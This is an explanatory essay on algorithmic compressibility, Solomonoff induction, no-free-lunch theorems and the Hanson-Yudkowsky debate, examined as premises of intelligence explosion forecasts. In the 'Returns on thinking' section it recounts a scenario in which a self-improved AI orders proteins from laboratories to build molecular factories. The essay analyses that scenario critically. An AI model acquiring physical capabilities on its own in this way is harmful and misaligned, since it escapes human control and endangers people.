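# Why physical regularities make learning cheap: the assumption of a compressible world in arguments about superintelligent prediction

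## What does it mean to call the world compressible?

Some forecasters expect that a superintelligent AI system, one far better than any human at reasoning and solving problems, would learn to predict and manipulate its surroundings after very little observation. Their forecasts rest partly on the assumption that a short set of rules generates most of what happens in the world. If so, a good learner can find the rules once and work out the particulars from them, rather than collecting facts one at a time as it would have to in a less orderly world. Computer scientists call data compressible if a much shorter set of instructions can reproduce it, and these forecasts assume the world is compressible in this sense.

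The assumption that the world is compressible matters most to arguments about an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next faster or larger. The deep-learning researcher François Chollet set out one version in order to criticise it. In that version, a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at general problem-solving designs better AIs, which design better ones still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) broadly accepts this description in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

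An argument for superintelligent prediction based on compressibility must show that the world's laws are simple, that a learner can find them from little data, and that knowing them is enough to predict or control the things that matter. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false. The vocabulary for distinguishing them comes mostly from the theory of computation.

### A dropped ball, counted in bits

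Suppose someone drops a ball from an 80-metre tower while a camera records its height 1,000 times over four seconds, each time to the nearest millimetre. Each reading is one of about 80,000 possible heights. Storing it takes 17 bits, because 17 yes-or-no choices can distinguish 131,072 cases. Storing all 1,000 readings this way takes 17,000 bits.

A rule can produce the same 1,000 heights from far fewer bits than the table, which uses 17 bits for each height. If air resistance is negligible, the height at time t is h = h₀ − gt²/2, where h₀ is the starting height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The starting height takes 17 bits. The value of g must be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre per second squared, because after four seconds of falling the error in height is eight times the error in g. That accuracy also takes roughly 17 bits. A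 program that applies the formula to the 1,000 times and prints the results might need another 300 bits in a compact language, or about forty characters of text. The total is about 350 bits, roughly a fiftieth of the size of the table.

Real readings scatter around the curve. If each reading falls within a band of eight neighbouring millimetre marks, 3 more bits per reading are enough to record which mark.

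| Description | Bits for 1,000 readings | Bits for 2,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Every height in full | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| Rule only, if the readings fit it exactly | about 350 | about 350 |
| Rule plus a correction for each reading | about 3,350 | about 6,350 |

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), the statistician Peter Grünwald uses a similar table of drop heights and fall times to explain how learning can amount to compression. He splits a description into two parts. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D|H) is the length of the data when described with the help of the hypothesis. The best hypothesis minimises the sum. For the scattered readings, L(H) is 350 bits and L(D|H) is 3,000 bits. A polynomial of degree 999 could pass through every reading exactly, so no corrections would be needed, but its thousand coefficients would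 take up at least about as much space as the table.

Compression is possible because the world has regularities, patterns that hold across many cases. An observer who sees some of the cases can therefore learn about the others. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) uses falling rocks as his model case. Two rocks dropped at the same time from the same height land at the same time, anywhere on Earth, in any weather, and whoever drops them. Regularities can also be statistical. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other order, and it can be compressed only to roughly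 7,200 bits.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. To call the world compressible is to claim that the full list of observations has a description length far below the length of the list.

That description length depends on the programming language. Between any two general-purpose languages, though, the difference never exceeds a fixed constant, however long the data, because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of the program. The constant hardly matters for long records, but Grünwald warns that it can outweigh everything else for short ones. An interpreter of 20,000 bits, for example, would be longer than the ball's entire table. One can even design a language in which a chosen string, however messy, has a description length of one bit. Rathmanner and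 Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, exclude such cases by assuming a "natural" language without built-in biases of this kind, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

### Priors and bits of evidence

A curve that follows the parabola for four seconds and then turns upwards fits the readings just as well, so the readings alone do not single out the parabola. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. In a learner that works with probabilities, this bias is a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Using Bayes' rule, the learner then multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

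A learner with no preference among possibilities would learn nothing. If it starts by treating every possible table of 1,000 heights as equally probable, then after 999 readings on the parabola it still considers every height equally likely for the last one. In MIRI's coin example, someone who starts by giving every sequence of heads and tails the same probability will still put the chance of another head at one half after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession has a more useful bias. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. But it cannot learn that heads and tails strictly alternate, which a person notices within a dozen tosses.

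Grünwald distinguishes a learner's bias towards short rules from the compressibility of what it observes. He argues that preferring simple models while the sample is small can be a good strategy even if the process that generates the data is very complex.

Evidence, like description length, is measured in bits. According to *That Alien Message*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, a learner cannot expect one additional bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose every surviving hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and those predicting a 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected share eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half and is only 0.18 when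 p is 0.9. A surprising bit can eliminate far more than half, but such bits are too rare to raise the average above half.

For the ball, suppose the learner already knows the form of the rule and lacks only h₀ and g. At 17 bits each, there are 2³⁴ possible pairs, about 17 billion, so a learner that starts with no preference among them should expect to need at least 34 bits. Two exact readings, one at the top and one near the ground, supply roughly 34 bits, so the other 998 are redundant.

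### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined these ideas into a general method of prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computable rules, meaning those that a computer program can carry out. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter explain the weights by treating all programs of some large maximum length as equally probable. A shorter program can be padded to that length with arbitrary bits at the end that do not affect its output. Every hypothesis gets some weight, but simpler ones get more because their programs are shorter and can be padded in more ways. With a maximum of 400 bits, a 350-bit program has 2⁵⁰ padded versions and a 390-bit program has 2¹⁰, so the first gets about a trillion times the weight of the second.

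The method then learns by running every program and discarding those whose output contradicts the observations so far. It predicts the next observation by adding up, for each possibility, the weights of the remaining programs that print it. Hypotheses that give only probabilities lose weight in proportion to how improbable they made the data, as Bayes' rule requires. Rathmanner and Hutter also report bounds on the method's total error, which grow with the length of the program that generates the data.

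No computer can carry this out. The list of programs is infinite, and no general procedure can identify in advance all the programs that will run forever without printing anything further. For the same reason, no program can always find the shortest description of the data it is given. A computer can approach Solomonoff's probabilities from below, but it cannot compute how close it has come. The method serves as a standard for comparing learners that can be built.

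### Laws, initial conditions and the features that matter

People who call the world simple may mean that its laws have short descriptions, that its initial conditions do, or that the features an agent cares about do. The ball's program combines all three, so it helps to separate them.

In Wigner's account, laws are conditional statements that yield some facts about the future from certain facts about the present. Classical mechanics gives the accelerations of bodies from their positions and similar data, but not which bodies exist, where they are or how fast they are moving. Physicists have to supply those particulars, the initial conditions, separately. Kiefer (2014) explains in *On the Concept of Law in Physics* that Newton's equation of motion fixes the whole course of a system, given the forces and every body's position and velocity at one moment. For the ball, the initial conditions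 are the height of the tower and the fact that the ball starts at rest. Even g depends partly on such particulars, since in Newton's theory of gravitation it follows from the mass and size of the Earth, which the theory does not predict.

Short laws are compatible with very long initial conditions. The physicist James Hartle, in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, describes a table of planetary positions over a hundred years. Newton's theory compresses the table to two short strings, one stating the theory and one giving the positions and velocities of the planets at one time. If the system is every particle in the universe, the string stating the theory stays the same, but the string giving the initial conditions becomes vastly longer than a few treatises on mechanics.

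The initial conditions of the whole universe might nevertheless have a short description, as *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) hypothesizes. The paper supposes a highly symmetrical early state from which quantum physics produces many different outcomes in parallel. The collection of all outcomes then has a short description, though any single outcome, including the one a given observer sees, takes an enormous number of bits to specify. Similarly, a few lines of code can print every thousand-digit number, but specifying one of them generally takes about a thousand digits.

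For this reason Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a complete theory must include the observer's location as well as the laws. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes his proposal as minimising the length of the theory plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer's experience within the world that the theory generates. The same applies on a small scale to filming a falling ball. To get from the formula to pixels, a learner needs bridging assumptions, which connect a law to what a sensor records. These specify where the camera stands, how many millimetres a pixel covers, and how much time passes between frames. They also add to the description's length in bits, but the 350-bit program left them out because its table already listed heights in millimetres.

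An agent rarely wants a description of everything. Wigner points out that the vast majority of facts about the present have no bearing on any given prediction. We can predict how long a rock will take to fall, for example, without knowing the weather. The features that matter can have a short description even if the world's full state does not. The air pressure in a room is one number, while recording the positions of all the air molecules would take more storage than anyone has.

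*Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* observes that particular kinds of systems show many regularities beyond those implied by the fundamental laws, and traces these to particular conditions and historical events. A learner could know all the fundamental laws and still not know these additional regularities. Hartle recalls his colleague Murray Gell-Mann asking, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why aren't you rich?" Hartle answered that knowing the wave function lets one predict very little with certainty, and not much that would help in making money.

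### Sample cost and computation cost

Description length does not directly measure sample complexity, which is how many observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Nor does it directly measure computational complexity, which is how much calculation it takes to find a rule, or to derive a prediction from the rule once found.

The ball shows that learning can take very little data but a great deal of computation. A few dozen exact readings contain more bits than the whole 350-bit program, so in principle a learner could need very few readings to find it. But a learner that tried every program of that length would face more than 10¹⁰⁵ candidates. A telephone directory for a large city is the opposite case. Looking up a number takes almost no calculation, but the digits follow no useful pattern, so a learner has to see nearly every entry to know the directory.

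Deriving predictions can take a lot of computation even when a learner already has both the laws and the initial conditions. Tegmark notes that information content measures only the size of a program, not how long it takes to run. A short program may need longer than the age of the universe to print its answer. Some measures also count running time. The speed prior, for example, adds the logarithm of a program's allowed running time to its length. This makes the predictions somewhat worse but lets a computer produce them.

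## How do arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on a regular world?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

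Good's argument depends in two places on whether the world is easy to learn about, though he doesn't discuss that or how the machine learns in this passage. To design a better machine, the first one must find out which designs work. And for people never to need another invention, the machine must be able to make every later one, including new medicines and crops. These succeed only if they fit the facts about bodies and soils, and the machine can work out those facts by thinking only if they follow from something it already knows.

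### Separate facts or general principles

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Much of their disagreement was about what knowledge is made of.

Hanson took his view partly from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own problem-solving rules, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He then started Cyc, a project in which people enter everyday facts by hand as logical statements that a reasoning program can combine. One statement might link "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". Hanson thought Cyc was promising and expected serious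 AI projects to import its contents.

Hanson saw the same pattern in the history of technology. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that usually accumulate across a large community.

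Yudkowsky held that general principles generate specific knowledge, so an AI with the right principles would not need to be given most facts. He proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English word in it with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, because its moves come from the rules and the position. He thought Cyc might still be able to count, but the test would show that it contained no knowledge of the real world. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI.

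Both men appealed to human history. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans outcompete animals whose adaptations had millions of years longer to accumulate, and credited the design of the human brain. Hanson replied that ordinary society would outcompete a group of people with better brains who were isolated in a forest, because society has accumulated so much knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the case for general principles with two drivers in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice moves to a new town and memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere. A town with 50 destinations has 1,225 pairs of destinations, and one map covers every pair because the routes share streets. If a bridge closes, Beth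 changes one entry on her map, while Alice has to relearn every route that crossed it.

The example is also consistent with Hanson's view. Someone had to survey the streets to make the map, and Beth can learn almost nothing from it about the streets of the next town. Her skill at reading maps carries over, but she needs a new map for each town. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one learner more general than another.

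### How the predictions fared

Several of the debaters' predictions can now be compared with what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Whom later events favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-entered facts lead to capable AI? | Cyc is promising | Cyc will not work | Yudkowsky: leading systems do without Cyc |
| Does AI need vast computing power? | Yes | A 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | Hanson: progress since 2012 has relied on rapid growth in computing power |
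| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Yes | Probably not | Hanson: most leading systems use one design, the transformer |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | A great deal of it | Much less, with the right design | Disputed |

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, are central to the dispute over human knowledge. Developers train them on a substantial fraction of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that content is important. But one fairly simple design handles law, chemistry and programming, which many readers count in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little complexity these systems needed, and that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. In the debate, though, he mostly predicted that a few insights would be enough and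 that human-level AI could learn many different jobs, neither of which is a clear prediction that a simple design would be enough.

Hanson's claim about content and Yudkowsky's claim about design can both be right. Human writing may contain regularities that a simple learner can find, even if the learner needs an enormous amount of text to find them. It is harder to say what this implies about how many observations are needed to learn about the world. Textbooks condense centuries of observation into a form meant for learners, so learning chemistry from them does not show that anyone could work out chemistry from a few observations. On the other hand, people become fluent from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Models may therefore need so much text because their learning methods are poor rather than because the world is irregular.

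Yudkowsky's best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2017 reached superhuman strength at Go within days without studying any human games. He took this as a sign that accumulated human skill counts for little. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much accumulated knowledge. Go also has exact rules that take little computation to simulate, so the program could generate as many games as it needed. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, started from records of human games.

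Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that his opponents might say real environments contain many facts that are hard to learn no matter how fast an AI thinks. He asked them to write that assumption down, because they were relying on it to rule out a rapid takeover. People who expect learning to be easy rely just as heavily on the opposite assumption.

### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more precise by asking about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself. He compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. In the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every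 two minutes.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so w units of work return only log(w). In base 10, a million units return 6, and reinvesting those 6 with the original million raises the return only to about 6.0000026. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, as one contributor among many in the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI quickly rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware.

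Yudkowsky cites human evolution in arguing for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous step, which suggests that gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could.

The three possibilities differ in how much ability a given amount of thinking produces, and none accounts separately for the time and effort of making observations. But the explosion scenario soon extends beyond the computer. Once the AI has used up its quick improvements, it is smart enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. For this to work, a protein's shape must follow from its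 sequence by a rule that the AI can find in existing data. The proteins must also work together much as the AI predicts, or it will need many rounds of trial and error. At this point the argument depends on chemistry being regular, as well as on whatever made self-improvement possible.

The Chicago reaction also shows how useful a known rule can be. Enrico Fermi had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite bricks would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team inserted neutron-absorbing rods as they added the 57th. Someone who kept adding bricks without a theory would have discovered the threshold only by crossing it. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking algorithms well enough to make such a calculation about AI.

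### Replacing experiments with thought

An AI that cannot work out a fact has to observe it. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) address the objection that experiments would hold an AI back. They accept that an AI would need experiments to move itself onto faster hardware, and that some of these might be impossible to speed up. But they say companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, rather than that physical processes are too slow. If laboratories were also running experiments as fast as physics allows, research would have hit two unrelated limits at the same time, which they consider an implausible coincidence. They conclude that a more intelligent AI should find quicker experiments. It might get the same information from a clever test on a tiny sample instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

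This makes it likely that experiments could run somewhat faster, but not that they could keep up with an AI 100 to 1,000 times as capable as a human, the increase Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind. They admit that they have no solid basis for saying where the limits are. Faster experiments also don't reduce the number of facts an AI must learn. If a thousand facts are independent of one another, a clever experimenter may measure them sooner but cannot infer any from the rest.

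Yudkowsky and Soares address the number of experiments more directly in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their supplement. They agree that even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but argue that better thinking reduces the need for tests. An AI might realise that old observations already contain the answer, or run several tests at once and separate the combined results. It might even skip testing and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

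How useful these methods are depends on how much the AI already knows. Ten equally likely guesses amount to only about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. The learner in the falling-ball example lacked 34 bits, so a device that had to work in every remaining case would need to handle about 17 billion cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They argue that careful thinkers had good reason to accept the theory before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it correctly accounted for a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They think Einstein's example shows how much a good reasoner can deduce from very little data. Yudkowsky has gone further elsewhere, claiming that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

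Einstein needed few new observations partly because Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and long records of planetary motion had already ruled out most alternatives. Gravity is also unusually easy to infer from limited data, since one short law covers planets, apples and light. His success is much weaker evidence about how many observations someone would need to understand the immune system.

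Yudkowsky and Soares expect the method to work in biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from the supplement, they argue that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. They describe a 1959 calculation by the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that all the world's books would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing 100 atoms per bit. Feynman could show from known facts about atoms that such storage was possible, decades before anyone could build anything close to it, but those facts were not enough to work out how to build it.

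They also describe the chemistry of living cells as a tangle that evolution patched together one change at a time, and see this as a reason to expect engineers to do better than nature. It is also a reason to expect that an AI working with cells would have to learn many particulars, because it could not deduce from a short list of principles which changes evolution happened to make.

### The argument step by step

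Combining these texts gives an argument with six premises:

1. AI systems become as good as the best human researchers at designing AI systems.
2. They design better systems, and the gains from each round are large enough to keep the process going.
3. They can tell which changes are improvements by running tests inside a data centre.
4. The learning methods they develop also work on subjects outside the data centre.
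5. Using those methods, a system can learn how the relevant parts of the world work from existing records and a few new observations.
6. This knowledge is enough to predict and control what matters.

If all six are true, AI systems could predict and manipulate the world soon after they match human AI researchers. The argument relies on the world being regular, but the strength of that assumption varies:

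- **Describable patterns:** the future resembles the past in ways that someone could describe.
- **Few rules:** the rules that matter are few, and a learner that has found them does not need to relearn them in new settings.
- **Little data:** a small number of observations is enough to find those rules.

Hardly anyone disputes that the world has describable patterns, since without them nobody could learn anything. Chollet's no-free-lunch objection is that no problem-solving method beats the others across all possible problems, which leaves open how well a learner can do in a world that has such patterns. But the existence of patterns is not enough to make learning easy. Most numbers in a telephone directory stay the same from year to year, yet someone learning the directory would still have to learn each number separately.

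A learner may need a lot of data even in a world with few rules. A short rule could make the ball turn upwards after four seconds, but a learner could not tell this from earlier readings. Nor can a learner infer many independent rules from a little data. Learning a thousand unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, takes at least a thousand bits of evidence. The assumption that a little data is enough therefore requires the assumption that the world has few rules.

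| Premise | What it assumes about regularity |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI research | Describable patterns, since plenty of data can make up for having many separate rules to learn |
| 2. Continuing gains | Describable patterns in how software performs; a sudden jump from a few insights also needs few rules |
| 3. Tests in a data centre | Describable patterns, since the AI can generate much of its own test data |
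| 4. Methods that work elsewhere | Few rules for learning, so that one inductive bias suits many subjects |
| 5. Learning from few observations | Little data, for physical and social subjects |
| 6. Prediction and control | More than any of the three: also initial conditions, enough computation and a means of acting |

Self-improvement in software and prediction of the physical world depend on different regularities. An AI can change one line of a program and rerun it from exactly the same starting state, which it cannot do with an epidemic. A system could therefore become extremely good at writing software while knowing little about how a particular disease spreads.

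In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research group Forethought expects a "software intelligence explosion" inside a data centre, followed by a separate period of broad deployment in which AI learns thousands of particular jobs. Even the software stage may be less regular than it looks, because some new algorithms work better when developers also use more computing power and data. Forethought says that if progress would be half as fast with computing power held constant, that could plausibly prevent the explosion.

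AI research also depends on material written by humans. Forethought says that today's AI systems know the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and pieces of code, not just from the paper that introduced it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and they may be worse at using it than they were at using the transformer. Forethought expects this to slow the intelligence explosion but not stop it, because AI systems could write new teaching material or develop methods that learn from fewer examples.

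Forethought connects the software stage to the wider world by distinguishing trained networks from learning methods. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. The human brain evolved for life on the savannah but can learn string theory. These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in many subjects, but weaker evidence that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and a student of string theory has years of schooling and centuries of earlier physics to draw on.

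Forethought answers that an AI which had become superintelligent at AI research would invent a method needing no more examples than a person does, and that it could collect those examples within a few months. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better methods would not solve the problem, because the relevant data for most skills does not exist. AI systems would have to get it through practice during deployment, which the essay expects to be laborious and expensive. How long that takes depends partly on how much an AI can learn from one case about the next. A few months might be enough if running one factory teaches it most of what it needs to run others, but it will have much more to learn at each one if every factory has its own machines, suppliers and undocumented workarounds.

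## When does regularity make learning cheap?

A learner that starts by treating every possible table of 1,000 heights as equally likely cannot use 999 readings to predict the last one. Likewise, if a forager considers all 1,024 ways of sorting ten kinds of mushroom into edible and poisonous equally likely, she learns nothing about the tenth kind by testing the other nine.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

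David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that his theorem averages over all possible yes-or-no sorting problems, counting each one equally. Every learner then gets half of the unseen cases right on average, so one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far does as well as a careful statistician. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready published a companion theorem showing that no method of searching for good solutions beats random search on average over all possible problems.

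Chollet relied on this result in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, the 2017 essay that MIRI answered. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because any problem-solver is specialised for some class of problems. He argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human, and doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A participant in an online discussion of the essay went further and claimed that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on most problems.

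In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky objected that the theorem averages over all possible worlds with equal weight, although ours is not a random draw from them. Humans can work on the Moon, which none of their ancestors visited, because electrons have the same charge there and thrown objects still follow regular paths. If each electron's charge were unrelated to the last one's, neither humans nor any other learner could function.

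Goldblum and colleagues cite a standard result that fewer than two in a million strings of any given length have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no useful pattern.

Goldblum and colleagues also checked whether real data look like random draws. They trained small neural networks to predict the labels in several tables of data, then added up the bits needed to store each network and correct its mistakes. For most of the tables, and for two standard collections of small labelled photographs, this took far fewer bits than listing the labels directly. They then rearranged tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into grids, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks still learned to predict the labels, which suggests that a preference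 for simple patterns is useful well outside the subject a network was designed for.

These data sets are not a representative sample of questions about the world, since people mostly collect and label data when they expect to find a pattern. Ruling out a random draw also doesn't show that learning takes few observations. A long table that compresses by only one per cent is certainly not random, but a learner would still have to collect nearly all of its entries one by one. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that general learning is impossible, but it doesn't establish how much observation general learning takes.

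### What ignorance costs

Yudkowsky ranks learning rules by how many kinds of environment they do well in, and illustrates the ranking with a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. We can measure the differences between the rules in bits. If a predictor gives probability p to the outcome that occurs, recording that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits. A predictor that always gives heads a 50 per cent chance needs 1 bit per flip. One that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance needs 0.45 bits for each head and 1.89 for each tail, or 841 bits over 1,000 flips with 730 heads.

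Laplace's rule starts at 50-50 and updates its estimate of the rate after each flip. It needs 846 bits for the same flips, so not knowing the rate adds about 5 bits in total, about 3 of them in the first hundred flips.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50-50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |
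| Laplace's rule, starting with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted | 843 | 530 | 1,016 |
| Told the true rate | 841 | 366 | 1,000 |

*Bits needed to record 1,000 flips that contain exactly the stated share of heads.*

The predictor in the fourth row comes from Yudkowsky's answer about the octopus. He suggests that the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble a learner with a strong initial expectation that it can revise. On the coin that rarely lands heads, this predictor needs 164 more bits than one that knows the true rate, while the plain rule needs 6 more. Its estimate is still 13 per cent after 1,000 flips, nearly twice the true figure. But the number of extra bits it needs per flip keeps shrinking, whereas the predictor that always predicts 73 per cent needs 1.4 extra bits on every flip of that coin.

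How much harm a wrong bias does therefore depends on whether the learner can correct it. Laplace's rule cannot correct its bias, because it always ignores the order of the flips. If heads and tails strictly alternate for 1,000 flips, the rule needs about 1,005 bits to encode them, the same as for a fair coin. A learner that also considers repeating patterns might need a few dozen.

### The bound on Solomonoff induction

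Solomonoff induction covers every computable pattern, yet it predicts almost as well as a forecaster who knew the true process from the start, provided that process has a short program. If the program is ℓ bits long, the method gives it a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). The probability the method assigns to any sequence is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each hypothesis, so it is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the true process assigns. In logarithms, this factor is a difference of ℓ bits, so Solomonoff induction needs at most ℓ more bits than the informed forecaster to encode the data, however much data there is.

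With exact readings, the falling ball's 350-bit program determines every reading, so a forecaster who knows the program needs no further bits. Solomonoff induction needs at most 350 bits, whether there are 1,000 readings or a million. Each time it gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, it uses up more than 1 of those bits, so it can make fewer than 350 such mistakes in total. This is the best mathematical support for the idea that a learner in a compressible world needs to find the rules only once.

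The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes in total, but not when it makes them. If the ball turned upwards after four seconds, the learner would make its remaining mistakes at the turn, after a long run of successful predictions.

The bound also doesn't limit computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). These programs stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits, and cryptographers believe that some of them produce strings no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose such a generator and its 128-bit key together take 3,000 bits. Solomonoff induction would need at most 3,000 bits to record a million binary digits of output, because it would soon identify the key. A fast learner that did not already have the key would need about a million bits, because it could do no better than 50-50 on each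 digit. Finding the key by trying every possibility would mean running the generator up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ times.

Learners that people can actually build have a weaker guarantee, which also depends on description length. Goldblum and colleagues apply it to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Suppose a classifier has a description of K bits and someone has tested it on n examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

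√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A 350-bit classifier needs about 49,000 examples to keep the excess below five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, and a 3,500-bit classifier needs about 486,000. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner often does well with far fewer examples. The number needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the rule, so it is small only when the rule is short.

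### Learning once and learning bit by bit

A learner that has found a short rule should soon have little left to learn. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby provide a way to check this in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), where they define predictive information as the number of bits that past observations carry about future ones.

Predictive information is the number of bits needed to record N observations, minus the part proportional to N. For long records, the total grows almost in proportion to N because most observations include some fresh noise. Subtracting the proportional part removes this noise, which doesn't help predict anything. Recording 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown rate takes 846 bits. Noise accounts for 841 of them, and the remaining 5 are what the flips reveal about the coin.

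The same calculation gives a learning curve, which shows how much worse the learner predicts the next observation than it would with perfect knowledge of the pattern. This gap equals the amount by which that observation increases the predictive information. If the predictive information has almost stopped growing, the learner already knows nearly everything it could use.

Bialek and colleagues simulated three rows of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first row, each magnet influenced its neighbours with a fixed strength. In the second, they drew a new strength at random every 400,000 magnets. In the third, they also let distant magnets influence one another, so there were many separate strengths to learn. In all three rows, the number of bits needed to describe N consecutive magnets grew almost linearly with N. Once they subtracted the proportional part, the remainder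 stayed constant in the first row, grew logarithmically in the second and as a power of N in the third.

Predictive information stops growing at a **finite** value if there is only a fixed amount to learn. For a sequence that repeats 0001, a learner that already knows the pattern only needs to find out which of the four positions it started from. That takes 2 bits, after which further digits add no information.

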